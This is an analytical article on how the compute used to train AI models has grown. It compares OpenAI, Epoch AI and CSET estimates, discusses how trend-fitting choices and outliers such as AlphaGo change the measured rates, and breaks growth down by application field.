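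Lowering the cutoff changes the growth rates only slightly. With a cutoff of 0.54 instead of 0.76, the large-scale group from 2016 to 2022 includes 32 models instead of 20, and its doubling time lengthens from 10.3 to 11.6 months. Many well-known models could be counted as large-scale or not, including OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, and the image generator DALL-E.

But a stable growth rate does not show that the group is a distinct kind of model. The rule would label some models "large-scale" even in data without a separate group. If the logarithms of compute followed a single bell curve, about 22% of models would score above 0.76. In the paper's data for 2016 to 2022, 20 of 83 did, or 24%. The case for a separate group therefore needs other evidence, such as signs that some companies had begun to spend money on a different scale.

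The measured growth rates also imply that any separation was temporary. The large-scale models started with about a hundred times the training computation of the others, but theirs grew 2.3x a year while the others' grew 4.4x. At those rates the gap would close after about seven years, around the end of 2022.

### What drove each period

Before 2010, the most likely limit on training compute was processor speed. Researchers who trained on one processor, for about as long as earlier researchers had, could use more compute only when processors got faster, so growth would have been close to Moore's law. OpenAI gives a similar explanation and adds that researchers also differed in how much they would spend on larger experiments.

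Visual Capitalist, a publisher of data graphics, lists 695,000 FLOP for training the Perceptron Mark I of 1957–58 and 81 billion for NetTalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce English text. That is an increase of more than 100,000x in 29 years, or a doubling every 21 months. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, took 18 trillion FLOP only five years later, so individual systems could be far from the trend.

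The faster growth after 2010 began with graphics chips (GPUs). They were already sold for video games, and they perform many multiplications at once, which training a neural network requires. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards. OpenAI estimated its training compute at about 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP by counting operations and 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP from chip time.

Researchers then used more chips, ran them for longer and bought faster ones. Google trained Xception, a later image model, on 60 GPUs for 30 days. By OpenAI's figures, Xception used 30 times as many chips as AlexNet, ran them for more than five times as long, and used chips with over five times the peak speed. These increases multiply to almost 900x, most of which came from using more chips and running them for longer.

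Sevilla and colleagues chose 2010 as the start of this period, although many histories of AI use 2012, the year of AlexNet. Researchers had suggested GPUs for machine learning by 2005, and by 2010 some had trained networks about as deep as AlexNet. Starting in 2012 instead changes the results only slightly, moving the doubling time from 5.6 to 5.7 months for the later period and from 21.3 to 19.6 months for the earlier one. The data show a change in slope but no sudden jump at either date.

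In late 2015, large companies began training some models on far bigger budgets. Sevilla and colleagues collected rough outside cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017 and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020, although GPT-3 used about 1.5 times as much compute. The early game-playing projects were unusually expensive, which helps explain why the compute used for these large-scale models seems to grow slowly after a high start.

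Runs of this size also needed dedicated clusters of many chips wired together to work on one job. *AI and Compute*, a 2022 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the 4,480 GPUs used to train Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model with 530 billion parameters. The model was too big for a single chip, so its developers spread each copy over 280 GPUs in 35 servers. The chips had to exchange results constantly, and engineers had to keep that traffic from slowing the run.

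### Extending the 2018 rate to GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 126 months after AlexNet. At one doubling every 3.4 months, that is 37 doublings:

4.7 × 10^17 × 2^(126 / 3.4) = 6.7 × 10^28 FLOP

The estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^25, so the prediction is about 3,200 times too high. The table compares this prediction with those from other starting points and rates.

| Prediction for the largest model in March 2023 | FLOP | Compared with GPT-4 |
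|---|---|---|
| From AlexNet, doubling every 3.4 months | 6.7 × 10^28 | 3,200x too high |
| From GPT-3, doubling every 3.4 months | 3.1 × 10^26 | 15x too high |
| From AlexNet, doubling every 5.6 months | 2.8 × 10^24 | 7.5x too low |
| From the large-scale trend in early 2022, doubling every 9.9 months | 2.0 × 10^24 | 11x too low |

The estimate of GPT-4's training compute is uncertain, but even at the top of the range implied by Epoch AI's "Speculative" label, it would be about 100 times below the prediction from the 2018 rate. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do 23 runs of GPT-4's size each month. At that pace, the site would need more than 11 years for a run of the predicted size, 6.7 × 10^28 FLOP.

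The trend had failed well before GPT-4. Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the computation used in the largest runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times between 2015 and 2018. Staying on the trend would have required a run about 100 times the size of GPT-3's, costing $200 million to $1.5 billion.

In 2018, cost alone was a reason to doubt that training compute would keep growing tenfold a year. OpenAI estimated that the hardware used for the largest runs cost a few million dollars and that the world's annual hardware budget was $1 trillion, and concluded that "absolute limits remain far away". But at that growth rate, with no fall in chip prices, spending would go from $5 million to $1 trillion in just over five years. OpenAI's forecast was cautious, saying only that it would be a mistake to be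 confident that the trend would stop in the short term.

CSET made a similar calculation in 2022 and found that the cost of one model would exceed US GDP in June 2026. If the compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, the date would move only to May 2027. June 2026 has now passed, and the most expensive known training run, Grok 4's, cost an estimated $490 million.

CSET used a different method and came much closer to GPT-4's training compute. It assumed that GPT-4 would have 17.5 trillion parameters, 100 times as many as GPT-3, and used a published equation to calculate the compute needed to train a language model of that size. The result was at least 450,000 petaFLOP-days, or 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is less than twice the present estimate. The estimate was close partly by luck, because GPT-4 reportedly has only 280 billion active parameters.

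The doubling time of 3.4 months estimated in 2018 did not hold, for two reasons. The estimate covered only five years, in which researchers went from a couple of gaming cards to hundreds of chips or more, a jump that a field can make cheaply only once. Its data also ended with game-playing systems that were exceptional even among large models, which made the fitted line steeper than the field's general growth. From AlexNet to GPT-4, compute doubled about every five months. Over those ten and a half years, a 3.4-month doubling time would have produced several thousand times as much growth.

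The 2022 large-scale trend erred in the opposite direction, underestimating the computation used to train GPT-4. Some underestimation is normal, since GPT-4 was the largest model of its time and the trend line runs through the middle of its group. But the slow growth rate also depended on a series that began with the same exceptional systems, which make growth look too slow when they come near the start of a series instead of at the end, where they make it look too fast.

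### Whether there were three periods or two

The data show a change in growth rate around 2010. The intervals for the doubling times before and after the change are far apart, whether the second period starts in 2010 or 2012. OpenAI also found a sharp change using a smaller sample and a different selection rule, though the two studies share many models and so are not fully independent.

The early data include only 19 models over nearly 60 years, too few to show whether growth switched abruptly from one rate to another or sped up gradually. In its 2024 update, Epoch AI raised the possibility that growth had accelerated smoothly over the long run.

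The third period is one way to describe the data. Sevilla and colleagues called their division tentative and wrote that they were "not confident in the distinction between large-scale and regular-scale models". They preferred it to a single trend partly because a single fast trend could not explain the years after 2017, but a single trend that slowed around 2018 could also explain them.

Later researchers have mostly dropped the third period. In 2024 Epoch AI replaced the cutoff of 0.76 with its top-ten definition, which depends less on outliers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) treats everything since 2010 as one deep learning era with growth of 4x to 5x a year. Although large companies started spending much more on single models after 2015, a chart of training compute can show this without a separate trend line.

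## Growth of the largest models compared with typical notable models

Since 2010, training compute has grown about 5x a year for the largest AI models and about 4x a year for notable models as a whole. The gap between the largest models and typical ones widened during the 2010s but has mostly narrowed since 2018. Part of that narrowing reflects which models are included in the database.

### Growth rates by group

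Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI published the main study in May 2024. They fitted a trend line to compute estimates for 333 notable models released since 2010, compared with 98 models in the 2022 study. They then repeated the fit for frontier models (those among the ten largest when released) and for the top models of three companies. The last two rows of the table come from later Epoch AI figures.

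| Group | Period | Growth per year | 90% CI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7–4.6x |
| Frontier models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9–5.7x |
| OpenAI's top models | August 2017 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 2.5–10.2x |
| Google DeepMind's top models | July 2012 to May 2024 | 4.9x | 3.8–6.1x |
| Meta's top models | July 2015 to May 2024 | 7.1x | 4.8–10.1x |
| Notable models, updated | 2010 to September 2025 | 4.7x | 4.3–5.2x |
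| Five largest language models at any time | since 2020 | 5x | 4–6x |

Each company's group contains every model that ranked among the ten largest the company had released. Google DeepMind's group also covers the older Google Brain and DeepMind labs. The samples are small and the intervals are wide, so the results are compatible with all three companies keeping pace with the frontier. Meta's rate is the highest, but Epoch AI labels its interval as 80% in one place and 90% in another. The estimated growth rate can depend more on which models are included than on which company is measured. OpenAI's five flagship GPT models alone give a rate of 10.9x a year, with an interval from 4.0x to 62.6x.

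The headline of Epoch AI's 2025 update gives growth in training compute of 4.4x a year for notable models, but the results table on the same page gives 4.7x. The page describes 428 models but lists about 440, so the text and the data may come from different revisions. Release date explains 60% of the variation in the logarithm of compute, so individual models are scattered widely around the trend line.

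The current headline growth rate on Epoch AI's dashboard, updated in November 2026, is 5x a year. It covers a narrower group, the five largest language models at any given time since 2020, whose training compute has grown about 10,000-fold. That growth would take 5.7 years at exactly 5x a year, so the underlying data probably end in late 2025. The training compute of notable language models as a whole grew much faster, at 9.5x a year from 2017 to 2024, because it started from a low level.

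The total computing power of the world's AI chips has grown 3.3x a year since 2022, according to the chapter highlights in Stanford HAI's 2026 report. This is not a growth rate for training compute, because most of those chips do other work at any given moment, but it is easy to mistake for one because the report's overview describes it as growth in "the computing power behind these models".

### A fortyfold gap

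If frontier models grow 5.3x a year and notable models 4.1x, the ratio between them grows by 5.3 / 4.1, or 1.29x, each year. From January 2010 to May 2024 that compounds to:

(5.3 / 4.1)^14.4 ≈ 40

If a frontier model used ten times as much compute as the average notable model in 2010, a frontier model in 2024 would have used about 400 times as much as the average. Another decade at the same rates would multiply the gap by 13. These figures are sensitive to rounding, because the study's appendix gives the two growth rates as 5.26x and 4.14x, which reduces the widening between 2010 and 2024 from 40x to 31x.

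Using only models released before June 2020, Sevilla and Roldán estimated that training compute grew 6.9x a year for frontier models and 3.2x a year for notable models. At those rates, the gap between the two groups would have widened about 3,000-fold by mid-2020. The figure for the whole period is only fortyfold, so the gap must have narrowed after that. They estimate that compute for frontier models has grown 4.2x a year since about 2018, almost the same rate as for notable models.

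The gap also depends on how large models are defined. Frontier growth is between 5.15x and 5.44x a year for any cutoff from the top five to the top twenty. But when Sevilla and Roldán applied the 2022 study's cutoff for large-scale models to the newer data, large models grew only 3.7x a year, slower than notable models overall. This is unsurprising, since a group chosen by its distance from the average will tend to rise with the average.

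The top-ten definition has the opposite problem of overstating how fast the largest systems grew. When a database holds few models, almost all of them rank in the top ten. If models are ranked only against others on Epoch AI's 2025 list, all 18 from 2010 to 2012 were among the ten largest when they came out, compared with two of 24 from 2018 and ten of 64 from 2023. The frontier line therefore starts at the level of the whole field and ends near the top of it.

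Frontier models are also part of the notable group, so they raise the average they are compared with. This effect is probably small, because the 2022 study found the same doubling time with and without its large-scale models.

### The median and the largest model each year

The table compares the largest model of each year with that year's median, using the models on Epoch AI's 2025 list. Half of the year's models are above the median and half are below.

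| Year | Models | Median (FLOP) | Largest (FLOP) | Largest ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 5 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 5.4 × 10^16 | 45 |
| 2012 | 8 | 2.9 × 10^17 | 6.0 × 10^17 | 2 |
| 2014 | 14 | 1.0 × 10^18 | 3.0 × 10^20 | 300 |
| 2016 | 15 | 3.5 × 10^18 | 6.6 × 10^21 | 1,900 |
| 2018 | 24 | 1.7 × 10^18 | 8.7 × 10^21 | 5,000 |
| 2020 | 32 | 1.0 × 10^21 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 310 |
| 2022 | 59 | 1.5 × 10^22 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 180 |
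| 2023 | 64 | 7.3 × 10^22 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 690 |
| 2024 | 54 | 3.2 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 12 |
| 2025, to September | 22 | 4.1 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 120 |

Straight lines fitted to the logarithms of all sixteen years' values, including the years not shown, give growth of 3.9x a year for the medians and 4.6x for the maxima. At those rates, the ratio of maximum to median would have grown about 15-fold over the period. But the actual ratio rose to about 5,000 in 2018 and then fell, and in 2025 it was less than three times its 2010 level.

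Between 2014 and 2018, the median training compute of notable models barely changed, while that of the largest model grew about 30-fold. In 2018, at least eight of the 24 notable models were small recurrent networks, an older type of language model, each trained with less than 10^18 FLOP. They were typically included because of a good result on a modest benchmark. By 2020, the median was nearly 600 times higher.

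A single entry can greatly change a yearly maximum. The list puts AlphaGo Zero (2017) at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 1/200 of OpenAI's 2018 estimate. The 2017 ratio is about 160 with the list's figure, but with OpenAI's it would be about 28,000, the highest of any year.

The regression line for notable models doesn't follow these medians exactly, because it tracks the average logarithm of compute. The average and the median agree when models are spread evenly above and below the middle. In 2023, a few tiny specialized models, such as PeptideBERT, a biology model trained with 5 × 10^16 FLOP, pulled the average down to the equivalent of about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than half the median. This difference is small compared with the several-hundredfold gaps between the largest and typical models, and it affects the growth rate only if the spread becomes more lopsided over time.

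### Why the recent median is probably too high

The median training computation rose 44-fold between 2023 and 2024, about ten times the usual yearly growth. Most of the jump probably comes from small models missing from the list in 2024, although developers also trained larger models that year. In 2023, 36 of the 64 listed models used less than 10^23 FLOP, compared with eight of 54 in 2024.

Small models take longer to qualify as notable and to enter the database. The number of notable models with known compute has fallen slightly since 2021. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) attributes this decline mostly to gaps in coverage. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) left 2024 out of its fit because of the lag.

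The cost criterion adds to the problem because the threshold in Epoch AI's *Inclusion* now rises with the cost of the most expensive model, which tends to raise the sample's lower end along with its top. The May 2024 study's notability criteria did not include cost, so this rule cannot explain the 4.1x figure. By April 2025, however, Kumar and Manning listed a fixed threshold of $1 million.

At Grok 4's estimated cost per operation, $1 million buys about 10^24 FLOP. Of the listed models, 12 of 64 used at least that much in 2023, compared with 42 of 54 in 2024 and 19 of 22 in 2025. The $1 million criterion also applies to older models, but few before 2020 cost that much, so it raises the recent end of the trend more than the early end.

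The rise in the growth rate for notable models, from 4.1x in the 2024 study to 4.7x in the 2025 table, is therefore weak evidence that ordinary AI development sped up. As small models from 2024 and 2025 are cited and added to the database, the recent medians should fall and the gap with the largest models should look wider again. The notable median would still describe unusually large models. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP, and only 156 of them counted as notable.

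### How much compute goes to the largest models

By Kumar and Manning's count, the largest model released in 2018 accounted for about 78% of the total training compute of that year's notable models. The largest model's share was about 46% in 2020, when it was GPT-3, and about 15% in 2022, when it was Google's Minerva. Small models contribute so little to the total that they barely affect this share, so its decline is better evidence than the medians that the very largest run stood out less after 2018. The share does depend on how many other large models the database includes.

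The total compute used to train AI models grew 6.3x a year from 2017 to 2023, faster than the compute of frontier models, because developers released more large models each year as well as bigger ones.

Kumar and Manning found a regular pattern in how the compute divides by size. Let *M* be the compute of the year's largest model. The share of the total that goes to models of size *m* or smaller is roughly:

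share = (*m* / *M*)^*k*

The exponent *k* was between 0.9 and 1.1 in the years studied. When *k* is 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest account for 90% of the compute, models ten to a hundred times smaller account for 9%, and so on. The largest model in 2023 was Gemini Ultra, and only five of the 64 models on Epoch AI's 2025 list were within a factor of ten of it.

Each tenfold step down in model size has a tenth as much compute, divided among models a tenth as large, so every step contains about the same number of models. The median then depends heavily on how small a model the database includes. If the models are spread evenly over six orders of magnitude below the largest, the median is about 1,000 times smaller than the largest. If the database omits the bottom three orders of magnitude, the median is only about 30 times smaller.

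## How statistical choices change the measured growth rate

In its May 2024 study, Epoch AI used a single database to produce several estimates of compute growth at the frontier, ranging from 3.3x to 5.4x a year. Over three years, compute grows 36-fold at the lower rate and 157-fold at the higher. The estimates differ because of which models they include, which years they cover and what shape of curve they fit.

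### Fitting a line and measuring its error

The straight line that researchers fit to the logarithms of compute has the equation:

log₁₀ *C* = *a* + *b* × *t*

Here *t* is the release date in years and *b* is the slope, so the yearly growth rate is 10^*b*. The best line minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. For notable models from 2010 to May 2024, *b* is 0.617, which gives growth of 4.1x a year.

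Epoch AI used the bootstrap to calculate a 90% confidence interval for the slope, as Sevilla and colleagues had done in 2022. It drew random samples of models with replacement, each as large as the original dataset, so some models appeared two or three times in a sample and others not at all. It then fitted a slope to each sample, and the middle 90% of those slopes form the interval.

The width of that interval depends mainly on three quantities: the typical distance of a model from the line in powers of ten (*s*), the number of models (*n*) and the length of the period in years (*T*). If the release dates spread evenly over the period, the standard error of the slope is roughly:

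standard error = *s* × √12 / (*T* × √*n*)

In the 2024 data, *s* is about 1.8, so a typical notable model is about 60 times above or below the trend line. With 333 models over 14.4 years, the formula gives a 90% interval of 3.8x to 4.5x a year for the growth rate. Epoch AI's bootstrap gave 3.7x to 4.6x.

### Lines, kinks, jumps and curves

Fitting a straight line assumes a constant growth rate. Epoch AI also tried a kink (two lines with different slopes that meet at a break date), a jump (two lines that need not meet) and hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. A kink or a jump always fits at least as closely as one line because it has more numbers to adjust. Epoch AI therefore compared the fits using two methods that penalize extra flexibility.

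The first is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = *k* × ln *n* − 2 × ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of adjustable values and *L* is the likelihood, a measure of how probable the data would be under the fitted curve. A lower score is better. With 333 models, each extra value adds 5.8 points to the score, so it is worth including only if it improves the fit by more than that.

The second is 10-fold cross-validation. The researcher splits the models into ten groups, fits the curve to nine, predicts the tenth, and repeats this until each group has been predicted once. The result is the average squared error on models left out of the fit.

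| Models | Shape | BIC | Cross-validation error | Latest growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable | line | 1,351.9 | 3.27 | 4.1x |
| | kink | 1,358.1 | 3.27 | 5.6x |
| | jump | 1,361.3 | 3.28 | 4.6x |
| | hyperbolic | 1,354.5 | 3.24 | keeps rising |
| Frontier | line | 239.3 | 0.74 | 5.3x |
| | kink | 201.4 | 0.63 | 3.3x |
| | jump | 195.1 | 0.60 | 4.4x |
| | hyperbolic | 276.1 | 1.02 | keeps rising |
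| Frontier, without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | line | 222.4 | 0.53 | 5.3x |
| | kink | 201.5 | 0.51 | 4.2x |
| | jump | 203.2 | 0.54 | 4.8x |
| | hyperbolic | 261.6 | 0.76 | keeps rising |

BIC values can only be compared within a group of models. For notable models, the straight line has the lowest BIC and the hyperbolic curve has the lowest cross-validation error, both by small margins. The kinked line beat the straight line in 42% of the bootstrap samples, so Epoch AI could not rule out that growth had sped up. The growth rate after the kink is very uncertain, with an interval from 3.9x to more than 100,000x a year, because in some samples the kink fell in late 2023 and the segment after it covered only a few months.

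The frontier data are clearer. The evidence that growth changed is very strong by BIC, since a kink or a jump has a much lower BIC than the line and did so in every bootstrap sample. The hyperbolic curve fits worst by both BIC and cross-validation. Once the AlphaGo systems are excluded, though, the kink barely improves predictions of unseen models, reducing cross-validation error only from 0.53 to 0.51, and the jump makes them slightly worse.

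For Google DeepMind's top models, Epoch AI kept a straight-line trend when its two measures of fit disagreed. Adding a jump to the trend lowered the BIC from 186 to 153, which favored the jump, but raised the cross-validation error from 1.37 to 1.50, which favored the line.

### The break around 2018

Epoch AI's preferred description of the frontier leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero and has the growth rate changing in January 2018. Growth after that date is 4.2x a year, with an interval of 3.6x to 4.9x. The change could have happened any time from October 2016 to August 2019.

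Epoch AI suggested, without much confidence, that researchers before 2018 used far less computing power than was available. They could scale up quickly on small but growing clusters until runs reached about 10^22 FLOP. Larger runs needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which were slower to arrive.

If the two AlphaGo systems stay in the data, the kink gives 3.3x a year (2.8x to 4.1x), the lowest of the published rates. Epoch AI calls this the best fit in the main text of its study, but the study's table shows a lower (better) BIC for the jump, which gives 4.4x (3.7x to 5.3x). Both systems came out in October 2017, just before the break, and were far larger than anything else at the time by the estimates then in use. A kink forces the two lines to meet near those points, which steepens the first line and flattens the second, while a jump lets the second line start lower.

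Sevilla and colleagues met the same problem in 2022 when they looked only at models that set a new record for training compute. Between 2016 and 2022 there were seven such models with the AlphaGo systems included and nine without them, because the two AlphaGo systems were so large that they kept smaller models from setting records. Including them lengthened the doubling time from 7.5 to 8.5 months. (The paper's text gives one year with them included, which does not match its table.) Sevilla and colleagues warned against fitting lines to record-setting models at all, because a few unusually expensive projects tend to dominate such samples.

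They also removed low outliers, meaning any model more than two standard deviations below the average for its time. These often came from new areas of research, such as poker and the card game Hanabi. They kept high outliers by default because they were interested in those models.

The AlphaGo question may no longer matter. Epoch AI's current list gives a far lower figure for AlphaGo Zero than OpenAI did, and only 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP for AlphaGo Master. On that list, they were the fifth and tenth largest models when they came out, so neither stands out. With these figures, the computation used for each year's largest model grew about 4.5x a year from 2010 to 2018 and 5.6x a year from 2018 to 2023, so growth did not slow. With OpenAI's older estimate of about 2 × 10^23 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, growth was more than 8x a year up to 2017 and about 2.5x a year from then to 2023. Comparisons between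 two single models are noisy, but this gap is wide enough that anyone citing the 2018 break should check which AlphaGo figures were used to find it.

### Lohn's analysis

Lohn's CSET report *Scaling AI* (2023) had already found a slowdown in Epoch AI's data. Lohn kept only models that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder, then compared a straight line with a kinked one. The BIC favoured the kinked line by 32 points, and he counts 5 to 10 points as strong evidence. Using the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters less, he estimated a one in fifty million chance that the straight line was better.

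Those odds only compare two shapes and don't account for errors in the estimates or for how the sample was built. Lohn's 10% rule makes the sample sensitive to single large systems. If he used the older figure for AlphaGo Zero, no later model below about 2 × 10^22 FLOP could qualify. The first later model on Epoch AI's list to pass that level is Megatron-BERT, from September 2019, so the sample would have had a gap of almost two years where the kink appears.

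Lohn also pointed to the lengthening gaps between OpenAI's GPT models, which were about 250 days from the first to the second, 500 to the third and 1,000 to the fourth. Compute rose by roughly 100x, 160x and 70x over those gaps, so the yearly growth rate fell steeply. But GPT-1 used only about 1/480 as much compute as the largest model of 2018, and much of the early growth came from catching up with larger models. Lohn expected costs and diminishing returns to slow growth, and thought it unlikely that anyone could train a model large enough to return to the trend of the 2010s. He may well be right about that trend, which was more than 11x a year at OpenAI's 2018 rate, but that doesn't mean growth fell below 4x a year.

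### Definitions and time windows

The table changes one choice at a time. Unless the first column gives other dates, the fit covers 2010 to May 2024.

| Choice | Growth per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten at release, one line | 5.3x | 4.9–5.7x |
| Top five to top twenty, one line | 5.15x to 5.44x | about ±0.5x each |
| Older definition of large-scale models, one line | 3.7x | 3.4–4.0x |
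| Top ten without AlphaGo, after a kink in 2018 | 4.2x | 3.6–4.9x |
| Top ten with AlphaGo, after a kink in 2018 | 3.3x | 2.8–4.1x |
| Notable models from February 2022 | 4.4x | 1.5–11.8x |

Several of these intervals don't overlap, even though they are estimated from the same models. Each interval measures only the uncertainty from which models are in the sample, given one definition and one trend shape. For frontier models, the choice of definition or shape affects the estimated growth rate more than sampling does.

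The fit with a jump matched the data better than the straight line at every cutoff from the top five to the top twenty. Epoch AI later ran a similar check on a fit starting in 2018, which gives growth of 4.2x a year. The result stayed about the same for the top five, ten and fifteen, and for starting years from 2017 to 2019. This suggests that the estimate doesn't depend much on those choices, but the fit uses the same database, so the check doesn't test whether the data are accurate.

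A short window matters much more. Only 27 months passed between February 2022, when Sevilla and colleagues published, and May 2024. If about 100 notable models came out in that period, the formula above gives an interval of 1.5x to 12.6x, close to the one Epoch AI found. Halving the window doubles the standard error, and offsetting that takes four times as many models. Claims that growth has sped up or slowed down based on two years of notable models therefore mostly reflect noise. Frontier models scatter less, typically about 5x from the trend line, but there are far fewer of them.

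### Errors that the bootstrap misses

Epoch AI labels individual compute estimates as accurate to within 3x, 10x or about 31x. Errors that vary randomly between models widen a bootstrap interval because they add to the scatter. But in a short series, one bad estimate can still change the measured growth rate a lot. Suppose the data include one frontier model a year and compute actually grows 4x a year. If the last estimate is 31x too low, the measured rate is 3.3x a year with ten years of data and 1.4x with four. If it is 3x too low, the measured rate is 3.8x with ten years and 2.9x with four.

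The bootstrap can't detect errors that many models share. Suppose that frontier compute grew 5.3x a year over six years, but every estimate for the last two years is 3x too low. The fitted rate would then be 4.2x a year, and resampling the same biased figures would give a narrow interval around that wrong rate. There is no evidence of an error that uniform, but the estimates that Epoch AI infers from benchmark scores can share a bias. The method tends to overestimate the compute of newer models and underestimate that of the very largest. These biases push the trend in opposite directions, but they may not cancel.

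The random factors that Sevilla and colleagues applied to their estimates don't solve this. They limited the factors to twofold because two estimation methods had differed by about that much on a few papers. That range is reasonable for well-documented models but far too narrow for closed ones. Random factors also average out over many models, so they can't account for a shared bias.

Late additions cause a similar problem. The bootstrap resamples only models already in the database, so the interval for a recent window doesn't account for the small models that Epoch AI will add later.

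The top-ten definition has its own flaw. The ten largest models so far will tend to get larger as more models come out, even if nobody trains at a larger scale than before. For example, if 90% of new models each year use 1 unit of compute, 9% use 10 units and 1% use 100 units, and the total number of models doubles each year, the average compute of the ten largest will tend to rise until all ten use 100 units.

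| Year | Models so far | Models of 100 units in the top ten | Models of 10 units in the top ten | Average of the top ten (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 9 | 13 |
| 2 | 200 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 400 | 4 | 6 | 25 |
| 4 | 800 | 8 | 2 | 63 |

The average here is the geometric mean, which a line on a logarithmic chart would follow. It grows fivefold in three years, or 1.7x a year, although the computation used by the median model stays at 1 unit and that used by the largest stays at 100.

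In the real data, most of this effect probably came before 2018. The share of new models that ranked in the top ten fell sharply between 2012 and 2018 and was no lower in 2023. An effect concentrated in the early years would make early growth look faster and could produce part of the kink. Varying the cutoff between five and twenty doesn't test for this, because the series starts from a nearly empty list at any of those cutoffs.

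### Predicting GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra from GPT-3

Epoch AI's projections from GPT-3 at 4x and 5x a year are retrodictions, meaning they use a growth rate to "predict" something that has already happened. The table compares them with projections at 3.2x and 6.9x a year, rates based only on data up to June 2020.

| Growth per year | Basis for the rate | GPT-4, March 2023 (FLOP) | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 (FLOP) |
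|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2x | notable models before June 2020 | 8 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^25 |
| 4x | data to May 2024 | 1 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
| 5x | data to May 2024 | 3 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
| 6.9x | frontier models before June 2020 | 7 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |
| **Epoch AI's estimate of the model** | | **2 × 10^25** | **5 × 10^25** |

Epoch AI took the close match at 4x and 5x as support for its recommended range, but the data behind those two rates already include GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems. A forecaster in June 2020 would have had only the 3.2x and 6.9x rates. Projecting at 3.2x gives less than half the estimated compute for each model, and projecting at 6.9x gives about three times the estimate for GPT-4 and five times the estimate for Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI called these projections reasonably consistent with the outcome. That is fair for a forecast made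 three years ahead, but the projections don't specifically support 4x to 5x.

The measured growth rate also depends on the starting point. In January 2020, four months before GPT-3, the largest models were Google's chatbot Meena and DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaStar, both at 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Compute grew 5.4x a year from those models to GPT-4, compared with 4.5x a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If the estimate for GPT-4 is off by 3x in either direction, a modest error for a model known mainly from leaks, its true compute could be consistent with almost any growth rate from 3.2x to 6.9x a year.

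## Growth by application: games, vision, language, video, biology and robotics

The lead in training compute moved between fields until GPT-3 took it in May 2020. Language models have held it since, though some also accept images. The table lists the largest known model in each field, with 2025 and 2026 models in the last column.

| Field | Largest known model | FLOP | Largest known from 2025–2026 |
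|---|---|---|---|
| Games | AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | about 2 × 10^23, with simulated games | none known |
| Image recognition | ViT-22B, 2023 | 1–6 × 10^23 | no estimate |
| Language | Grok 4, July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4 |
| Video | Movie Gen, 2024 (largest reported figure) | just under 10^25 | Veo 3, judged above 10^25 |
| Image generation | no reliable figure | probably below 10^25 | no estimate |
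| Biology | Evo 2, February 2025 | about 2.2 × 10^24 | Evo 2 |
| Robotics | PaLM-SayCan, August 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | a version of Nvidia's Cosmos, 1.4 × 10^24 |

### Games

*Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) lists AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both from 2017, as the first models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. They used over ten times as much compute as any earlier model, most of it on simulated games.

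Simulated play takes a lot of compute because the program evaluates many possible future positions before each move, and each evaluation takes a forward pass through the network. Learning from a position takes about as much compute as three forward passes. If a program evaluates 1,000 positions per move and later learns from that move once, playing uses more than 300 times as much compute as learning.

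That ratio may explain why OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero is roughly 300 times the one on Epoch AI's current list. In August 2025 Epoch AI said that its figures for frontier models leave out compute used to run simulations or generate training data, although its documentation on estimation includes that compute for AlphaGo Zero. On Epoch AI's list, the first model above 10^23 FLOP was AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II and took 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP in October 2019. On OpenAI's figure, the first was AlphaGo Zero, which held the record until GPT-3.

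OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, took 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP to train in 2019. No larger game system has appeared since, and Epoch AI searched for game-playing models above 10^25 FLOP and found none. This is probably because more compute stopped producing useful gains, not because data ran short, since game programs generate their own. A program that already beats every human at Go has little left to gain, and its skill doesn't carry over to work that customers pay for. Language models offered companies a product with many more uses, and GPT-3 cost a fraction of what outsiders estimated for AlphaGo Zero.

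### Vision

Image recognition drove much of the early growth in deep learning. The largest model of 2018 was an image classifier, ResNeXt-101 32x48d, which used 8.7 × 10^21 FLOP. Training compute grew about 5.8x a year from AlexNet in 2012 to that model. By November 2019 the largest classifier was Noisy Student, from Google and Carnegie Mellon University, which used 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, about a quarter of AlphaStar's total.

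Google's ViT-22B was the only purely image-recognition model that Rahman and colleagues considered near the frontier in 2024. Its training used more than 10^23 FLOP, the threshold for their list. It used no more than 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP, because that is Epoch AI's total for RT-2, a Google DeepMind robot model that includes ViT-22B and other parts. Training computation therefore grew by at most about 2.4x a year from ResNeXt to ViT-22B, far more slowly than before 2018.

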